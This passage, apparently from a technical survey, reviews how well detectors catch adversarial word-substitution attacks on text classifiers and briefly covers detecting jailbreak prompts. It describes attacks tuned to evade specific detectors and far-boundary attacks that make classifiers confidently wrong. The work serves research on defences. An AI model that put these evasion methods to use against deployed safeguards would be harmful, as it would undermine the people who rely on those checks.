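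The other gap concerns the embeddings. Nguyen and Luu report in their appendix that they fine-tuned each language model on the classification task for ten epochs, or passes through the training data. Fine-tuning adjusts the embeddings until a simple classifier can separate the classes, so an embedding reflects the prediction and how confident it is. Most clean reviews then lie far from the border between classes. An attack that stops as soon as the prediction changes leaves its text near that border, where a generator trained on clean reviews had few examples to learn from. The measured distance may therefore partly reflect an uncertain prediction, even if the review reads normally.

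The random edits do not rule this out. Most of them presumably left the prediction unchanged, so those reviews would have stayed inside their class. They also used synonyms, whereas BERT-Attack replaces the most influential words with words that BERT proposes. A better control would be a set of clean reviews on which the classifier's confidence is as low as on the adversarial ones. If these lay as far from the manifold as the adversarial reviews, the detector would be responding to low-confidence predictions rather than to tampering.

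### Residue detection

In *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, Raina and Gales (2022) looked for signs of an attack in parts of the embedding that matter little to the classifier. They first applied principal component analysis to the embeddings of clean texts. This method finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary next most, and so on through all 768 dimensions. In a fine-tuned model, the first few directions hold almost all the information the classifier uses.

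A successful attack has to change these leading components. Raina and Gales expected it also to leave a "residue" in the middle directions, where clean texts vary less, but little in the last directions, because the model suppresses nearly all variation there. They tested this by keeping only five neighbouring components at a time. The classifier did best with the leading components and the detector with those from about the fifth to the tenth, so the "middle" begins just after the directions that the classifier needs.

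The detector itself is a linear classifier that works on the whole embedding F(x) of a text x:

P(adversarial | x) = σ(W·F(x) + b).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and W and b contain 769 learned values in total. Raina and Gales trained the detector on clean texts and a version of each attacked with PWWS-style synonym substitution. They compared it with four other detectors.

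- **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class average, in units that allow for how much the class varies in each direction.
- **Perplexity** measures how improbable a language model finds the text.
- **Uncertainty** measures how unsure the classifier is.
- **FGWS** replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks how much the prediction changes.

| F1 | IMDB | Twitter (emotions) | AG News (news topics) | DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) |
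|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residue | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Uncertainty | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| FGWS | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Perplexity was almost useless, because its score was close to the 0.67 that flagging every text would achieve. Residue detection came first on three of the datasets but third on DBpedia.

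The attacks in this experiment replaced up to 25 words in IMDB and DBpedia texts, 6 in tweets and 40 in AG News items, whose median length is 44 words by Yoo and colleagues' count. A news item with most of its words replaced is unlikely to read naturally, so the score of 0.95 is little evidence of how well the detector finds careful edits. The attack also succeeded on only 52% to 77% of the texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. Raina and Gales trained the detector on an attacked version of every text, so some of their examples cannot have changed the classifier's prediction. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise edited texts in general, including harmless ones.

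Their own measure of residue also does not explain how well the detector works. It is the average shift between clean and attacked texts across all directions, in standard deviations. The shift was smallest on IMDB, at 0.18, where the detector scored 0.91, and largest on DBpedia, at 1.36, where it scored 0.80. However, an average over hundreds of directions may hide a strong signal in a few of them.

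The size of each edit seems to affect detection. Raina and Gales also attacked the Twitter classifier by adding small amounts of noise directly to its input embeddings, which no real attacker could do through text. These changes fooled the classifier about as often as word substitutions did, but were about a tenth of the size. The residue detector's F1 was only 0.67 against the smallest of them. Replacing a word is a larger change and disturbs more than the prediction. The Twitter detector, though trained on substitutions, also scored 0.81 against an attack that appends three words to the tweet.

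### Attacks that avoid the detector

Raina and Gales then repeated the attacks with an added rule that rejected any replacement that led to detection. The success rate fell to less than a third of its original value on all four datasets, from 0.70 to 0.19 on IMDB, from 0.77 to 0.23 on Twitter, from 0.65 to 0.16 on AG News and from 0.52 to 0.14 on DBpedia.

The search had to find texts that the classifier puts in the other class and that look clean to the detector, so the surviving texts are all undetected examples. There are at least two possible explanations for how they met both conditions. A text that really belongs to the other class satisfies both, so the search may have favoured edits that changed the label. But the survivors may also have kept their labels and passed because of a weakness in the detector, which is linear, has 769 values, and was not retrained on them. Relabelling both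 the survivors and the texts that the detector caught could help to decide between these explanations, but Raina and Gales report no relabelling.

Yoo and colleagues tested a different detector. To approximate an attacker with full access to the model, who could work directly on the detector's score, they continued an attack until the classifier put the text completely in the wrong class. The resulting texts evaded the detector. They were less similar to the originals, as one would expect if their meaning had changed, but they also had more grammatical errors and higher perplexity, which one would not expect of ordinary texts from another class. An abnormal text can therefore have an embedding that is normal by the detector's measure. Software produced the similarity, grammar and perplexity scores, so they don't show how many of these texts had lost their original labels.

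### Density estimation

The detector in that experiment was robust density estimation, which needs no adversarial examples for training. Yoo and colleagues take the embeddings of clean training texts from just before the classifier's final layer and fit a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each class. A new text counts as adversarial if its embedding has a low probability under these distributions.

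A direct fit in 768 dimensions is unstable because the embeddings hardly vary in some directions, with a measured variance of around 10⁻¹². The probability formula divides by this variance, so a negligible difference in such a direction can dominate the score. Yoo and colleagues remove most of these directions with kernel PCA, a version of principal component analysis that can also capture curved patterns, and keep 100 dimensions.

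Unusual training texts are also a problem, because they pull the centre of the Gaussian towards themselves and widen it. The minimum covariance determinant method searches for the most compact subset of the texts, by default slightly more than half of them, and fits the Gaussian to that subset alone. Kernel PCA and the compact subset both help most on short texts. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, a plain Gaussian caught 33.3% of TextFooler's attacks on BERT at a false positive rate of 10%. Kernel PCA raised this to 61.3%, and the compact subset raised it to 66.1%.

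Robust density estimation had the highest AUC in 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier that Yoo and colleagues tested. For attacks on BERT, its AUC was between 0.95 and 0.99 on IMDB and AG News, but between 0.81 and 0.88 on SST-2. FGWS caught more PWWS attacks than robust density estimation did in several settings, probably because PWWS often introduces rare words.

Part of this success depends on attacks stopping at the decision boundary. When Yoo and colleagues made TextFooler and PWWS continue past it, though less far than in their strongest attack, the detector's AUC on IMDB fell in every case. The largest drop, from 0.986 to 0.929, was for TextFooler against RoBERTa. Perplexity and FGWS improved on the same attacks, because going further past the boundary requires replacing more words. Closeness to the boundary therefore accounts for some of what density estimation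 measures, but far from all of it, since an AUC of 0.929 is still high.

### Neighbours and local dimension

Other detectors describe a text by its neighbours, without assuming an overall shape for the data. Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, assume that texts with the same predicted class share a part of the manifold. An attack moves a text into another class's part, where they expect it to still differ from the texts around it. They don't separately consider edited texts that really belong to the new class.

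Their first detector estimates local intrinsic dimension, which describes how the number of neighbours grows with distance from a single point. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from a text to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

LID = −1 / [average of log(rᵢ / r_k)].

If three neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 4, the average logarithm is −0.69 and the dimension is about 1.4. If they lie at 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.052 and the dimension is about 19. A high value means that none of the text's neighbours is much closer than the others, as happens when points spread out in many directions. Liu and colleagues compute the dimension at each of BERT's 12 layers and train a simple classifier on the results.

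Liu and colleagues' second detector, MDRE, measures the distance from a text to the nearest training text with the same predicted class. It measures this distance in the embedding spaces of four language models and combines the four results. They tested both detectors on balanced data, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The attacks misspelled words, substituted words, or translated the text into other languages and back. The task in MultiNLI, the second dataset, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

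| Accuracy | IMDB: misspelling | IMDB: substitution | IMDB: back-translation | MultiNLI: misspelling | MultiNLI: substitution | MultiNLI: back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local dimension | 0.914 | 0.841 | 0.909 | 0.733 | 0.585 | 0.615 |
| MDRE | 0.919 | 0.756 | 0.951 | 0.702 | 0.632 | 0.681 |

Detectors that measure distance can't easily tell an unfamiliar text from a manipulated one, as the weak results on MultiNLI suggest. MultiNLI's test sentences came from different kinds of source than its training sentences, so ordinary texts were also far from the training data.

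Liu and colleagues also ran the attacked texts, all of which had fooled one BERT classifier, through classifiers based on RoBERTa, XLNet and BART. On IMDB, these classifiers gave the original label to 79% to 87% of the word-substituted reviews, but to only 30% to 33% of the back-translated ones. Because IMDB has two classes, each classifier gave the other back-translated reviews, about two thirds of them, the same changed label as BERT had, although it labelled 93% to 95% of clean reviews correctly.

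One plausible reason is that translation often changed the reviews' verdicts, but nobody relabelled the reviews, and the models may instead share a weakness. MDRE detected these texts better than any others, with an accuracy of 0.951, so even if many labels changed, that did not make the reviews hard to detect. Translating a whole review into another language and back can leave traces unrelated to its class.

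Tonni and Dras (2023), in *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples*, compare a text's neighbours with the training examples that most affect its prediction. Influence functions estimate how the prediction would shift if a given training example counted slightly more. In earlier work on images, the influential examples were also near neighbours for ordinary images but not for adversarial ones. Tonni and Dras find the 500 most helpful and 500 most harmful training examples for each text, then train a detector on how near these are to the text. They report that it outperformed several strong earlier detectors. The method takes a lot of computation, so they sampled only 6,000 training examples when estimating influence.

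### Masking and refilling words

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, use the manifold in a looser way and compute no distance. Their detector, MLMD, assumes that a language model trained to fill in missing words produces text near the manifold. It hides each word in turn, asks RoBERTa for three replacements, and runs the classifier on every rebuilt text. The score for a text of n words is

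S = (number of rebuilt texts that keep the original prediction) / 3n.

Clean texts should score close to 1, because refilling a word rarely changes the class. Adversarial texts should score lower, because RoBERTa tends to replace the attacker's words with more ordinary ones. In tests of 500 clean and 500 adversarial texts each, MLMD's highest accuracy was 0.984 on AG News, 0.967 on IMDB and 0.901 on SST-2.

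The manifold may account for little of this performance. When Zhang and colleagues left the hidden words blank instead of refilling them, accuracy against TextFooler's attacks on a BERT news classifier fell only from 0.983 to 0.961, so most of the signal came from removing a word. This is consistent with their explanation that TextFooler is easy to catch because its examples lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, where hiding a single word can undo the attack.

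A label-changing example need not be fragile in this way, because "The food was bad" gets the same score whether a customer or an attack produced it. Short sentences also cause false alarms, because their sentiment may depend on a single word. In "The food was ___", RoBERTa could well fill the blank with a word of the opposite sentiment.

MLMD needs three classifier runs for every word, or about 940 for an average IMDB review. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs with GradMLMD, which they presented in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*. They first checked which words affected MLMD's results and found that at least 70% could be skipped with little effect. To identify these words in advance, GradMLMD computes the gradient for each word, which measures how strongly a small change in the word's embedding would affect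 the classifier's loss. It then masks only the 30% of words with the largest gradients.

F1 fell by more than half a percentage point in only five of 48 settings. GradMLMD's accuracy was 0.868 against TextFooler's attacks on a BERT classifier for SST-2, compared with the 0.901 published for MLMD in 2023. Both papers argue, without testing it, that an attacker would struggle to evade the detector because the text would have to stay on the manifold while still fooling the classifier. Their argument also leaves out the attacker's simplest option, which is to write an ordinary text of the other class.

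### Prompts to large language models

Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, also apply these geometric measures to prompts for large language models. They try to detect jailbreak prompts, which are meant to make a model produce harmful output. They first train a small network to recognise which of several collections a harmless prompt came from, and then use the network's internal representation of each prompt as an embedding.

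One of their two measures is the local intrinsic dimension of the whole prompt. They estimate it, up to a constant factor, as μ / (w − μ), where μ is the average distance to the nearest neighbours and w is the distance to the farthest of them. They use whole prompts because the neighbours of single words were often function words such as "the", which carry little meaning.

The other measure treats the prompt as a path from word to word and asks how sharply it bends. If θ is the angle between the vectors u and v of two consecutive words, the curvature is

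θ / (1/‖u‖ + 1/‖v‖).

Yung and colleagues include the lengths ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ because they take a longer vector as a sign that a word carries more meaning. A large angle between two long vectors therefore counts for more than the same angle between the shorter vectors of two function words.

Yung and colleagues report that a classifier using both measures detected about 99% of adversarial prompts. This is weak evidence that the measures would detect word substitutions, because the adversarial prompts here are jailbreaks. A jailbreak prompt has no original class for an edit to preserve, and it may differ from a harmless prompt in topic, length and format as well as in any deliberate manipulation. The result does show that such measures can separate two collections of text without using the target model's own embeddings.

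### How many attacks could pass for ordinary text

A detector's results limit how many automatic attacks could have produced ordinary texts of another class. The last column below gives the largest clean-like share, meaning attacks distributed exactly like clean text, that Yoo and colleagues' results for BERT allow. It uses the limit from the detection rate or the limit from AUC, whichever is stricter. (Their F1 scores confirm that the published figures are detection rates, despite the wording of their definition.)

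| Dataset and attack | Detected at 10% false positives | AUC | Largest possible clean-like share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 96.6% | 0.977 | 4% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 87.8% | 0.952 | 10% |
| IMDB, BAE | 93.8% | 0.969 | 6% |
| IMDB, TF-adj | 98.8% | 0.987 | 1% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 95.8% | 0.969 | 5% |
| AG News, PWWS | 88.7% | 0.954 | 9% |
| AG News, BAE | 96.6% | 0.969 | 4% |
| AG News, TF-adj | 98.2% | 0.975 | 2% |
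| SST-2, TextFooler | 66.1% | 0.877 | 25% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 54.3% | 0.866 | 27% |
| SST-2, BAE | 48.0% | 0.810 | 38% |

On the longer texts, automatic attacks seldom produced anything that could pass for ordinary text, whatever its label. Labels may still have changed often. Suppose a third of TextFooler's attacks on IMDB changed the label, roughly the share that Asthana and colleagues found in their own sample. The detector missed only 3.4% of the attacks, so even if every missed review had a changed label, it must have caught about 90% of the label-changing reviews. A changed label would then have offered little protection from detection, perhaps because the attack stops near the border between labels or leaves odd words behind.

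Label changes could explain much more on SST-2. The share they could explain is largest for BAE, which can replace "good" with "bad" in a short sentence without any check on similarity. TF-adj, the version of TextFooler with thresholds based on human judgements of meaning, produced only about 80 successful attacks from 1,700 sentences. Many of the looser attacks' successes on short sentences may therefore have depended on edits that changed the meaning.

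But short sentences also give a detector less information, and a low detection rate may only reflect a weak detector. FGWS caught 79.9% of the PWWS attacks on SST-2, which lowers the largest possible clean-like share from 27% to 22% for the same texts. A better detector might lower it further. TF-adj's attacks were also the easiest to catch on IMDB and AG News, as one would expect if changed meanings caused the misses. However, the difference from TextFooler was only about two percentage points, and TF-adj's strict thresholds may explain it by leaving the attack fewer ways to get far past the border.

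The test sets limit what these experiments can show about label change. Nguyen and Luu, Raina and Gales, and Yoo and colleagues all used attacks that search automatically for a changed prediction, so a changed label always came with any other marks the search left on the text. Testing reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the verdict would separate the effect of a changed label from the effect of those marks. If the embeddings of these reviews lay among those of clean reviews, a changed label could be enough to escape a distance-based detector, even though automatic attacks rarely escape one on long texts.

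## Experiments with detectors that test words and predictions

Other detectors look for signs of an attack in a text's words, or in how the classifier's prediction responds when those words change. An attack may not produce a particular sign for reasons unrelated to the correct label, so if one of these detectors misses an attack, that is weak evidence that the attack changed the correct label.

### Rare replacement words

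Attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, measured this using the natural logarithm of how often each word occurs in the classifier's training data. When PWWS attacked a RoBERTa classifier on SST-2, the replaced words averaged 4.8 and their replacements averaged 2.9. Excluding replacements that never occur in the training data raises the second average to 4.0, which still makes a typical replacement less than half as common as a typical replaced word. On IMDB, also excluding such words, a typical replacement was about a seventh as common.

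Their detector, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), tries to undo such swaps. Write φ(x) for the log frequency of a word x. For every word with φ(x) below a threshold δ, the detector collects WordNet synonyms and nearby words in an embedding space, and substitutes the most frequent of them if it is more common than x. It then flags the text X if

f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ,

where X′ is the rewritten text, y is the class predicted for X, and f(X)_y is the classifier's confidence in that class. Mozes and colleagues set γ so that the detector flagged at most 10% of ordinary validation texts.

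In one example, the classifier marked the sentence "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as positive with 99.9% confidence. After PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", the classifier marked it as negative with 56.3% confidence.

1. It looks up the frequency of each word and finds that "impertinent" and "odoriferous" are rare.
2. It replaces them with the most common of their candidates, which happen to be "smart" and "sweet".
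3. It runs the classifier on the rewritten sentence, which comes out as positive with 99.9% confidence. Confidence in "negative" is now 0.1%.
4. It subtracts 0.001 from 0.563. The drop of 0.562 is large, so it flags the sentence.

A reader could reasonably think an impertinent, smelly comedy is a bad one, in which case the edit changed the sentence's true label. The detector would flag the sentence either way, because it reacts to the rare words.

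The detector also misses both attacks that preserve a text's label and attacks that arguably change it. In a lukewarm film review, an attack replaced "old" with "ancient" in "the same old killings". The detector left "ancient" in place because the word was common enough, and the classifier's prediction stayed wrong. The replacement didn't change the review's verdict, so a changed label can't explain this miss. In another missed example, "special anime magic" became "special anime deception" and "hard to resist" became "laborious to hold", and many readers would call the result negative. Unusual names in ordinary texts cause false alarms. The detector rewrote "tony hawk" as "kevin pitch" and "jersey shore techno" as "new sea music", which changed the classifier's prediction for a sentence that nobody had attacked.

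Mozes and colleagues leave open how well the detector would work if the replacements were as common as the original words. In preliminary experiments, attacks limited to such replacements became much weaker because fewer candidate words were available.

### Unstable predictions

*VoteTRANS* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2023) is based on the observation that changing one more word in an attacked text often returns the prediction to the original class. For each word in the input, the detector takes replacements from an existing attack and runs the classifier on the text with each replacement in place. The resulting predictions count as votes. The detector flags the text if, for any word, the vote is tied or the majority disagrees with the prediction for the input as received.

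For example, the PWWS attack changed "test wireless public transport" to "tryout radiocommunication public transport" in a news item about a project, and the predicted topic changed from science and technology to business. Replacing "radiocommunication" with "radio" or "wireless" restored the original topic, so the vote on that word contradicted the prediction.

Other classifiers, called support models, can also vote. Against PWWS attacks on a small news classifier, adding RoBERTa as a support model raised F1 from 0.952 to 0.965. A support model helps when the attack exploits a weakness that only the target classifier has. If the edit changed the text's true label, a good support model should match the new prediction and give no warning.

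The next table gives F1 for detecting attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, when VoteTRANS used the same replacement lists as the attack. The Rotten Tomatoes reviews average only 19 words.

| Attack | IMDB | AG News | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.838 |
| IGA | 0.958 | 0.965 | 0.869 |
| TextFooler | 0.978 | 0.967 | not reported |
| BAE | 0.977 | 0.858 | 0.791 |

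A detector can get scores like these while raising many false alarms. On the short reviews, the detector caught 80.8% of BAE's attacks, with an F1 of 0.791. Because the test data were balanced, these figures imply that it also flagged about 23% of ordinary reviews. When it used PWWS's replacement lists against BAE instead, its F1 fell to 0.655, slightly below the 0.67 it would get by flagging every review.

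Nguyen-Son and colleagues also examined the misses on short reviews and attribute 40.7% of them to originals whose predictions were already unstable. In one example, the attack changed "children" to "child", giving "your child will be occupied for 72 minutes". This made an unstable prediction stable. In the original, 29 of 39 one-word replacements changed the prediction, but in the edited version only 1 of 42 did. Neither version gives a clear verdict, so this miss isn't a clear case of a review crossing from one class to the other.

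The voting also takes a lot of computation. With RoBERTa as a support model, the detector needed an average of 216 predictions for a news item and 1,151 for an IMDB review.

### Words that do not fit

*RTD-Guard* needs only two predictions from the classifier. It uses the unchanged discriminator from ELECTRA, a language model. The discriminator was trained to identify words in a text that a generator had replaced with plausible alternatives. RTD-Guard hides the five tokens that the discriminator rates as most likely to be replacements, then compares the classifier's confidence before and after. By default, it flags the text if confidence in the predicted class changes by more than 0.3.

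In one example, TextFooler-style substitutions turned a police force's "fraud squad chief" into its "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier changed the story's label from science and technology to world news with 54% confidence. RTD-Guard hid most of the new phrase, and the classifier restored the original label with 96% confidence. Deleting the suspicious tokens or replacing them with other words worked almost as well as hiding them, so most of the benefit comes from finding the substituted words.

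Looking for words that don't fit should cause fewer false alarms than looking for words that matter to the prediction. In an ordinary review, the words that matter most are often those that express the reviewer's opinion, and hiding several of them can change the prediction and cause a false alarm. The words that look least natural are more often names and rare terms, and hiding those is less likely to change the prediction.

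*RTD-Guard* reports results on the benchmark of Yoo and colleagues, who had tested FGWS on it. The table gives the share of attacks on BERT that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 10%.

| Dataset | Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | FGWS | 82.4% | 91.0% | 64.3% | 63.8% |
| AG News | RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |
| IMDB | FGWS | 84.6% | 88.2% | 62.1% | 72.6% |
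| IMDB | RTD-Guard | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| SST-2 | FGWS | 60.8% | 79.9% | 34.7% | too few attacks |
| SST-2 | RTD-Guard | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

On IMDB, FGWS missed 38% of BAE's attacks and RTD-Guard missed 2%. Most of the texts that FGWS missed lacked rare words but were not ordinary reviews of the other class, since RTD-Guard could tell them from ordinary reviews. The density-estimation experiments allowed up to 10% of PWWS's attacks on IMDB to be distributed exactly like clean text. RTD-Guard's detection rate lowers that limit to about 2%.

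The missing results for SST-2 matter because detectors do worst on that dataset and changed labels could explain the most there. RTD-Guard's default of hiding five tokens also seems unsuited to very short texts. It would remove all four words of "The food was bad", whether or not the sentence was adversarial.

### When each mark is missing

Which attacks a detector misses most depends on the sign of tampering it looks for. The table lists each sign, when an attack leaves little of it, and the evidence for this.

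| Mark | Detector | Missing when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | FGWS | The replacements are common words | On SST-2, FGWS caught 79.9% of PWWS's attacks but 34.7% of BAE's |
| Odd wording overall | Perplexity | Few words change | On IMDB, AUC rose by 2 to 6 points when attacks replaced more words |
| A word that does not fit | RTD-Guard | The new word suits its context | With a small discriminator, it caught 96.1% of TextFooler's attacks on AG News but 90.9% of BAE's |
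| An unstable prediction | VoteTRANS | The classifier is confident in the new class | F1 was 0.792 on AG News at 90% confidence or more, with only 19 attacked texts |

The full-sized discriminator removed the gap between BAE and TextFooler, so a large language model may detect substituted words that fit their context well enough for a small one to miss. ELECTRA may also be particularly well suited to detecting BAE's substitutions, because BAE and ELECTRA's generator both fill hidden words with a model's predictions.

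*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* tests its detector on BERT-Attack, which also takes its replacements from BERT. The detector hides the 20 words that matter most to the prediction, one at a time, and measures how far the text's embedding moves each time. It was less accurate on BERT-Attack than on TextFooler or a misspelling attack in all six combinations of dataset and classifier. Accuracy ranged from 0.755 to 0.870 on BERT-Attack and from 0.859 to 0.919 on TextFooler. Even when attacks had changed only one to six words in a Yelp restaurant review, more than 80% of the changed words were among the 20 that the detector examined.

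Attacks that take replacement words from BERT are often the hardest to detect, for two possible reasons. The words fit the context, which removes one sign that detectors look for. BERT also readily proposes words of the opposite sentiment, which can change the text's correct label. Detection rates alone can't separate these effects.

In nearly all of these experiments, the attackers did not try to evade the detector. Yoo and colleagues cite 2017 work by Carlini and Wagner showing that attackers with partial knowledge of a detector of adversarial images can easily defeat it.

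### Far-boundary examples

In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) investigated how much detectors depend on attacks stopping as soon as the prediction changes. Among examples from ordinary attacks, those that robust density estimation caught had a small gap between the two most probable classes, and those it missed had a larger gap.

They then tested detectors on what they call far-boundary examples. The classifier must not only change its answer on the edited text x* but also be confident in the new one:

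f(x*) ≠ f(x) and p(f(x*) | x*) ≥ ε.

They set ε to 0.9 for reviews and news, and to 0.7 for SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These values made the classifier about as confident on the edited texts as on natural ones.

Several detectors did much worse on far-boundary attacks. On SST-2, density estimation detected 62.9% of TextFooler's ordinary attacks but only 31.9% of its far-boundary attacks. A detector that used only the classifier's confidence fell from 64.0% to 31.2%. The two methods' similar rates on ordinary attacks suggest that much of what density estimation measures on short sentences is low confidence.

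Yin and colleagues describe such results as worse than random guessing because F1 fell below 0.5, the score of a detector that flags half of all texts at random. At the 10% false positive rate they used, random flagging would catch 10% of attacks and have an F1 of 0.17. Density estimation remained well above chance on the far-boundary examples, with an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.865 on the ordinary ones. This fall in AUC is similar to the one Yoo and colleagues found on IMDB, but the detection rate at a low false positive rate halved.

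### Two kinds of uncertainty

Yin and colleagues based their own detector, ADDMU, on the assumption that a classifier's prediction for an attacked text can be uncertain even when the new class has a high probability. ADDMU estimates two kinds of uncertainty.

**Model uncertainty** is how much the prediction varies when the classifier itself changes slightly. ADDMU runs the text through the classifier ten times, each time switching off a random 20% of its internal units. If p_ij is the probability of class i in run j, p̄_i is its average over N runs, and there are C classes, then

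MU(x) = (1/C) Σ_i (1/N) Σ_j (p_ij − p̄_i)².

**Data uncertainty** is how much confidence the classifier loses when the text changes slightly. ADDMU makes up to 100 copies of the text with random tokens hidden. If y is the original prediction and x_j is one of N copies, then

DU(x) = (1/N) Σ_j (1 − p_y(x_j)).

The two numbers are on different scales, so ADDMU compares each with values from clean training texts. Let q_m be the share of clean texts with at least as much model uncertainty, and q_d the corresponding share for data uncertainty. The detector adds their logarithms, following a statistical procedure called Fisher's method, and treats a low total as suspicious:

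log q = log q_m + log q_d.

Suppose q_m is 0.05 and q_d is 0.10, so their product is 0.005. If the two uncertainties were independent among clean texts, a product this small would occur with probability 0.005 × (1 − ln 0.005), or about 3%. They are probably correlated, so that figure is probably too low. Ranking texts by the product can still be useful, because the experimenters choose the cut-off directly from the false positive rate they allow.

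The table shows detection rates for attacks on BERT at a false positive rate of 10%. Each cell lists the rate for ordinary attacks first, then the rate for far-boundary attacks.

| Dataset and attack | Density estimation | Confidence alone | ADDMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 62.9% → 31.9% | 64.0% → 31.2% | 67.1% → 62.0% |
| SST-2, BAE | 44.2% → 19.5% | 45.1% → 12.8% | 45.9% → 51.4% |
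| AG News, TextFooler | 96.0% → 71.9% | 95.2% → 82.0% | 99.2% → 97.5% |
| AG News, BAE | 96.4% → 68.8% | 96.0% → 79.2% | 96.4% → 83.7% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 72.0% → 31.5% | 73.9% → 66.0% | 78.7% → 72.8% |
| Yelp, BAE | 65.2% → 66.4% | 68.3% → 69.1% | 72.5% → 76.3% |
| SNLI, TextFooler | 46.3% → 43.1% | 56.7% → 26.8% | 68.9% → 53.6% |
| SNLI, BAE | 41.7% → 34.6% | 41.4% → 18.3% | 48.2% → 34.9% |

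ADDMU usually lost less than the other two, but far-boundary attacks did affect it, contrary to what Yin and colleagues say. It lost more than 13 percentage points on both SNLI attacks, and against a RoBERTa classifier on SST-2 its detection rate for TextFooler fell from 78.4% to 54.6%. Yin and colleagues also tuned ADDMU's settings on a small set of attacked texts, but used the published settings for density estimation.

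Results from different papers are hard to compare directly. Density estimation caught 72.0% of TextFooler's attacks on Yelp in this experiment but 95.8% in the one *RTD-Guard* reports, although both experiments attacked a BERT classifier.

### Confidence and changed labels

A confident prediction could be a sign that the attack changed the sentence's true label. A good classifier should label "The food was bad" as negative with high confidence. An attack that continues until the classifier is 90% confident may therefore produce a sentence that really is negative, and a detector would find nothing abnormal in it.

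Yin and colleagues asked workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes in these examples preserved the sentence's meaning, but did not ask them for labels. The average rating on SST-2 was 3.96 for ordinary attacks and 3.90 for far-boundary attacks. On Yelp, the averages were 4.11 and 4.08. The small differences are some evidence that far-boundary attacks do not change the correct label much more often than ordinary ones. However, an average can hide a minority of sentences whose meaning was reversed, and one of the three attacks in the sample only misspells words, which rarely reverses a verdict. In a separate study, Yin and colleagues did ask people to relabel attacked texts, but only texts from ordinary attacks.

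Their printed examples show that a classifier can be confident in a new answer even when the text's correct label has not changed. In a news item about Cisco's investment in a Tokyo research centre, the far-boundary edit changed "announced" to "mentioned" and "five years" to "five decades". This made the report false but hardly changed its topic, yet the classifier was 95% confident in its new answer.

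The perplexity results also count against the idea that far-boundary examples are mostly ordinary texts of another class. On SST-2, perplexity detected 31.2% of TextFooler's ordinary attacks and 41.9% of its far-boundary attacks, and its detection rate also rose on the other three datasets. If continuing the attack had mainly produced ordinary sentences, perplexity should have detected fewer of them. Many of the labels may still have changed, since a sentence can both change class and read badly.

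The choice of classifier may affect how often an attack changes a sentence's true label. For BAE's ordinary attacks on SST-2, ADDMU's F1 was 0.589 when the target was BERT but 0.922 when it was a BiLSTM, an older and less accurate kind of network, so short sentences do not always prevent detection. A weaker classifier may be fooled by edits that keep the label, while fooling BERT with a few words may more often require a real change of sentiment. The difference could also come from how each detector works with each network, since density estimation scored only 0.212 on the BiLSTM examples. Yin and colleagues report no human labels for those examples that would decide between these explanations.

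## Studies in which people relabel whole texts

People have labelled many other attacked texts. Researchers usually shuffle edited and unedited texts together, withhold the original labels and ask people to classify each text. They then compare how often people's labels match the dataset's labels in each group.

People need to label the unedited texts too, because they sometimes disagree with the dataset's labels even on those. A review may be lukewarm, the dataset may be wrong, or the reader may be careless. If people give the dataset's label to 90% of unedited texts and 70% of edited ones, the edits account for only about 20 of the 30 percentage points of disagreement on the edited texts. In a careful study, each person sees only one version of a text, because their first answer could influence their second.

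### Checks by the attacks' designers

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on 100 film-review sentences and 100 sentence pairs from the inference dataset SNLI. For each task, two native English speakers classified a shuffled mix of original and edited texts. The two versions received the same label for 92% of the film-review sentences and 85% of the inference pairs. With only 100 texts, the true rate for film reviews could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 96%. The speakers may also have seen both versions of some texts, which would raise the agreement.

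An example from their error analysis helps explain the lower figure for inference. If the first sentence says that a kid with a red hat is running, the second sentence, "a kid is running", must be true. If an attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the second sentence, that sentence may or may not be true, so the correct label changes from entailment to neutral. The same swap in a film review would rarely change whether the review is positive or negative.

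Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, ran a much larger check of their own attack. They had 297 online workers label 500 original and 500 adversarial texts from film reviews and Wikipedia comments, with about three workers per text. The workers correctly labelled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the adversarial texts. Almost all the mistakes in both groups were on a few ambiguous texts.

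That is weak evidence about word substitution, because TextBugger mostly misspells words (for example, turning "foolish" into "fo0lish") and seldom replaces a whole word. The workers also marked errors, finding 30.1% of the ones the attack had added and 38.0% of the ones already in the texts.

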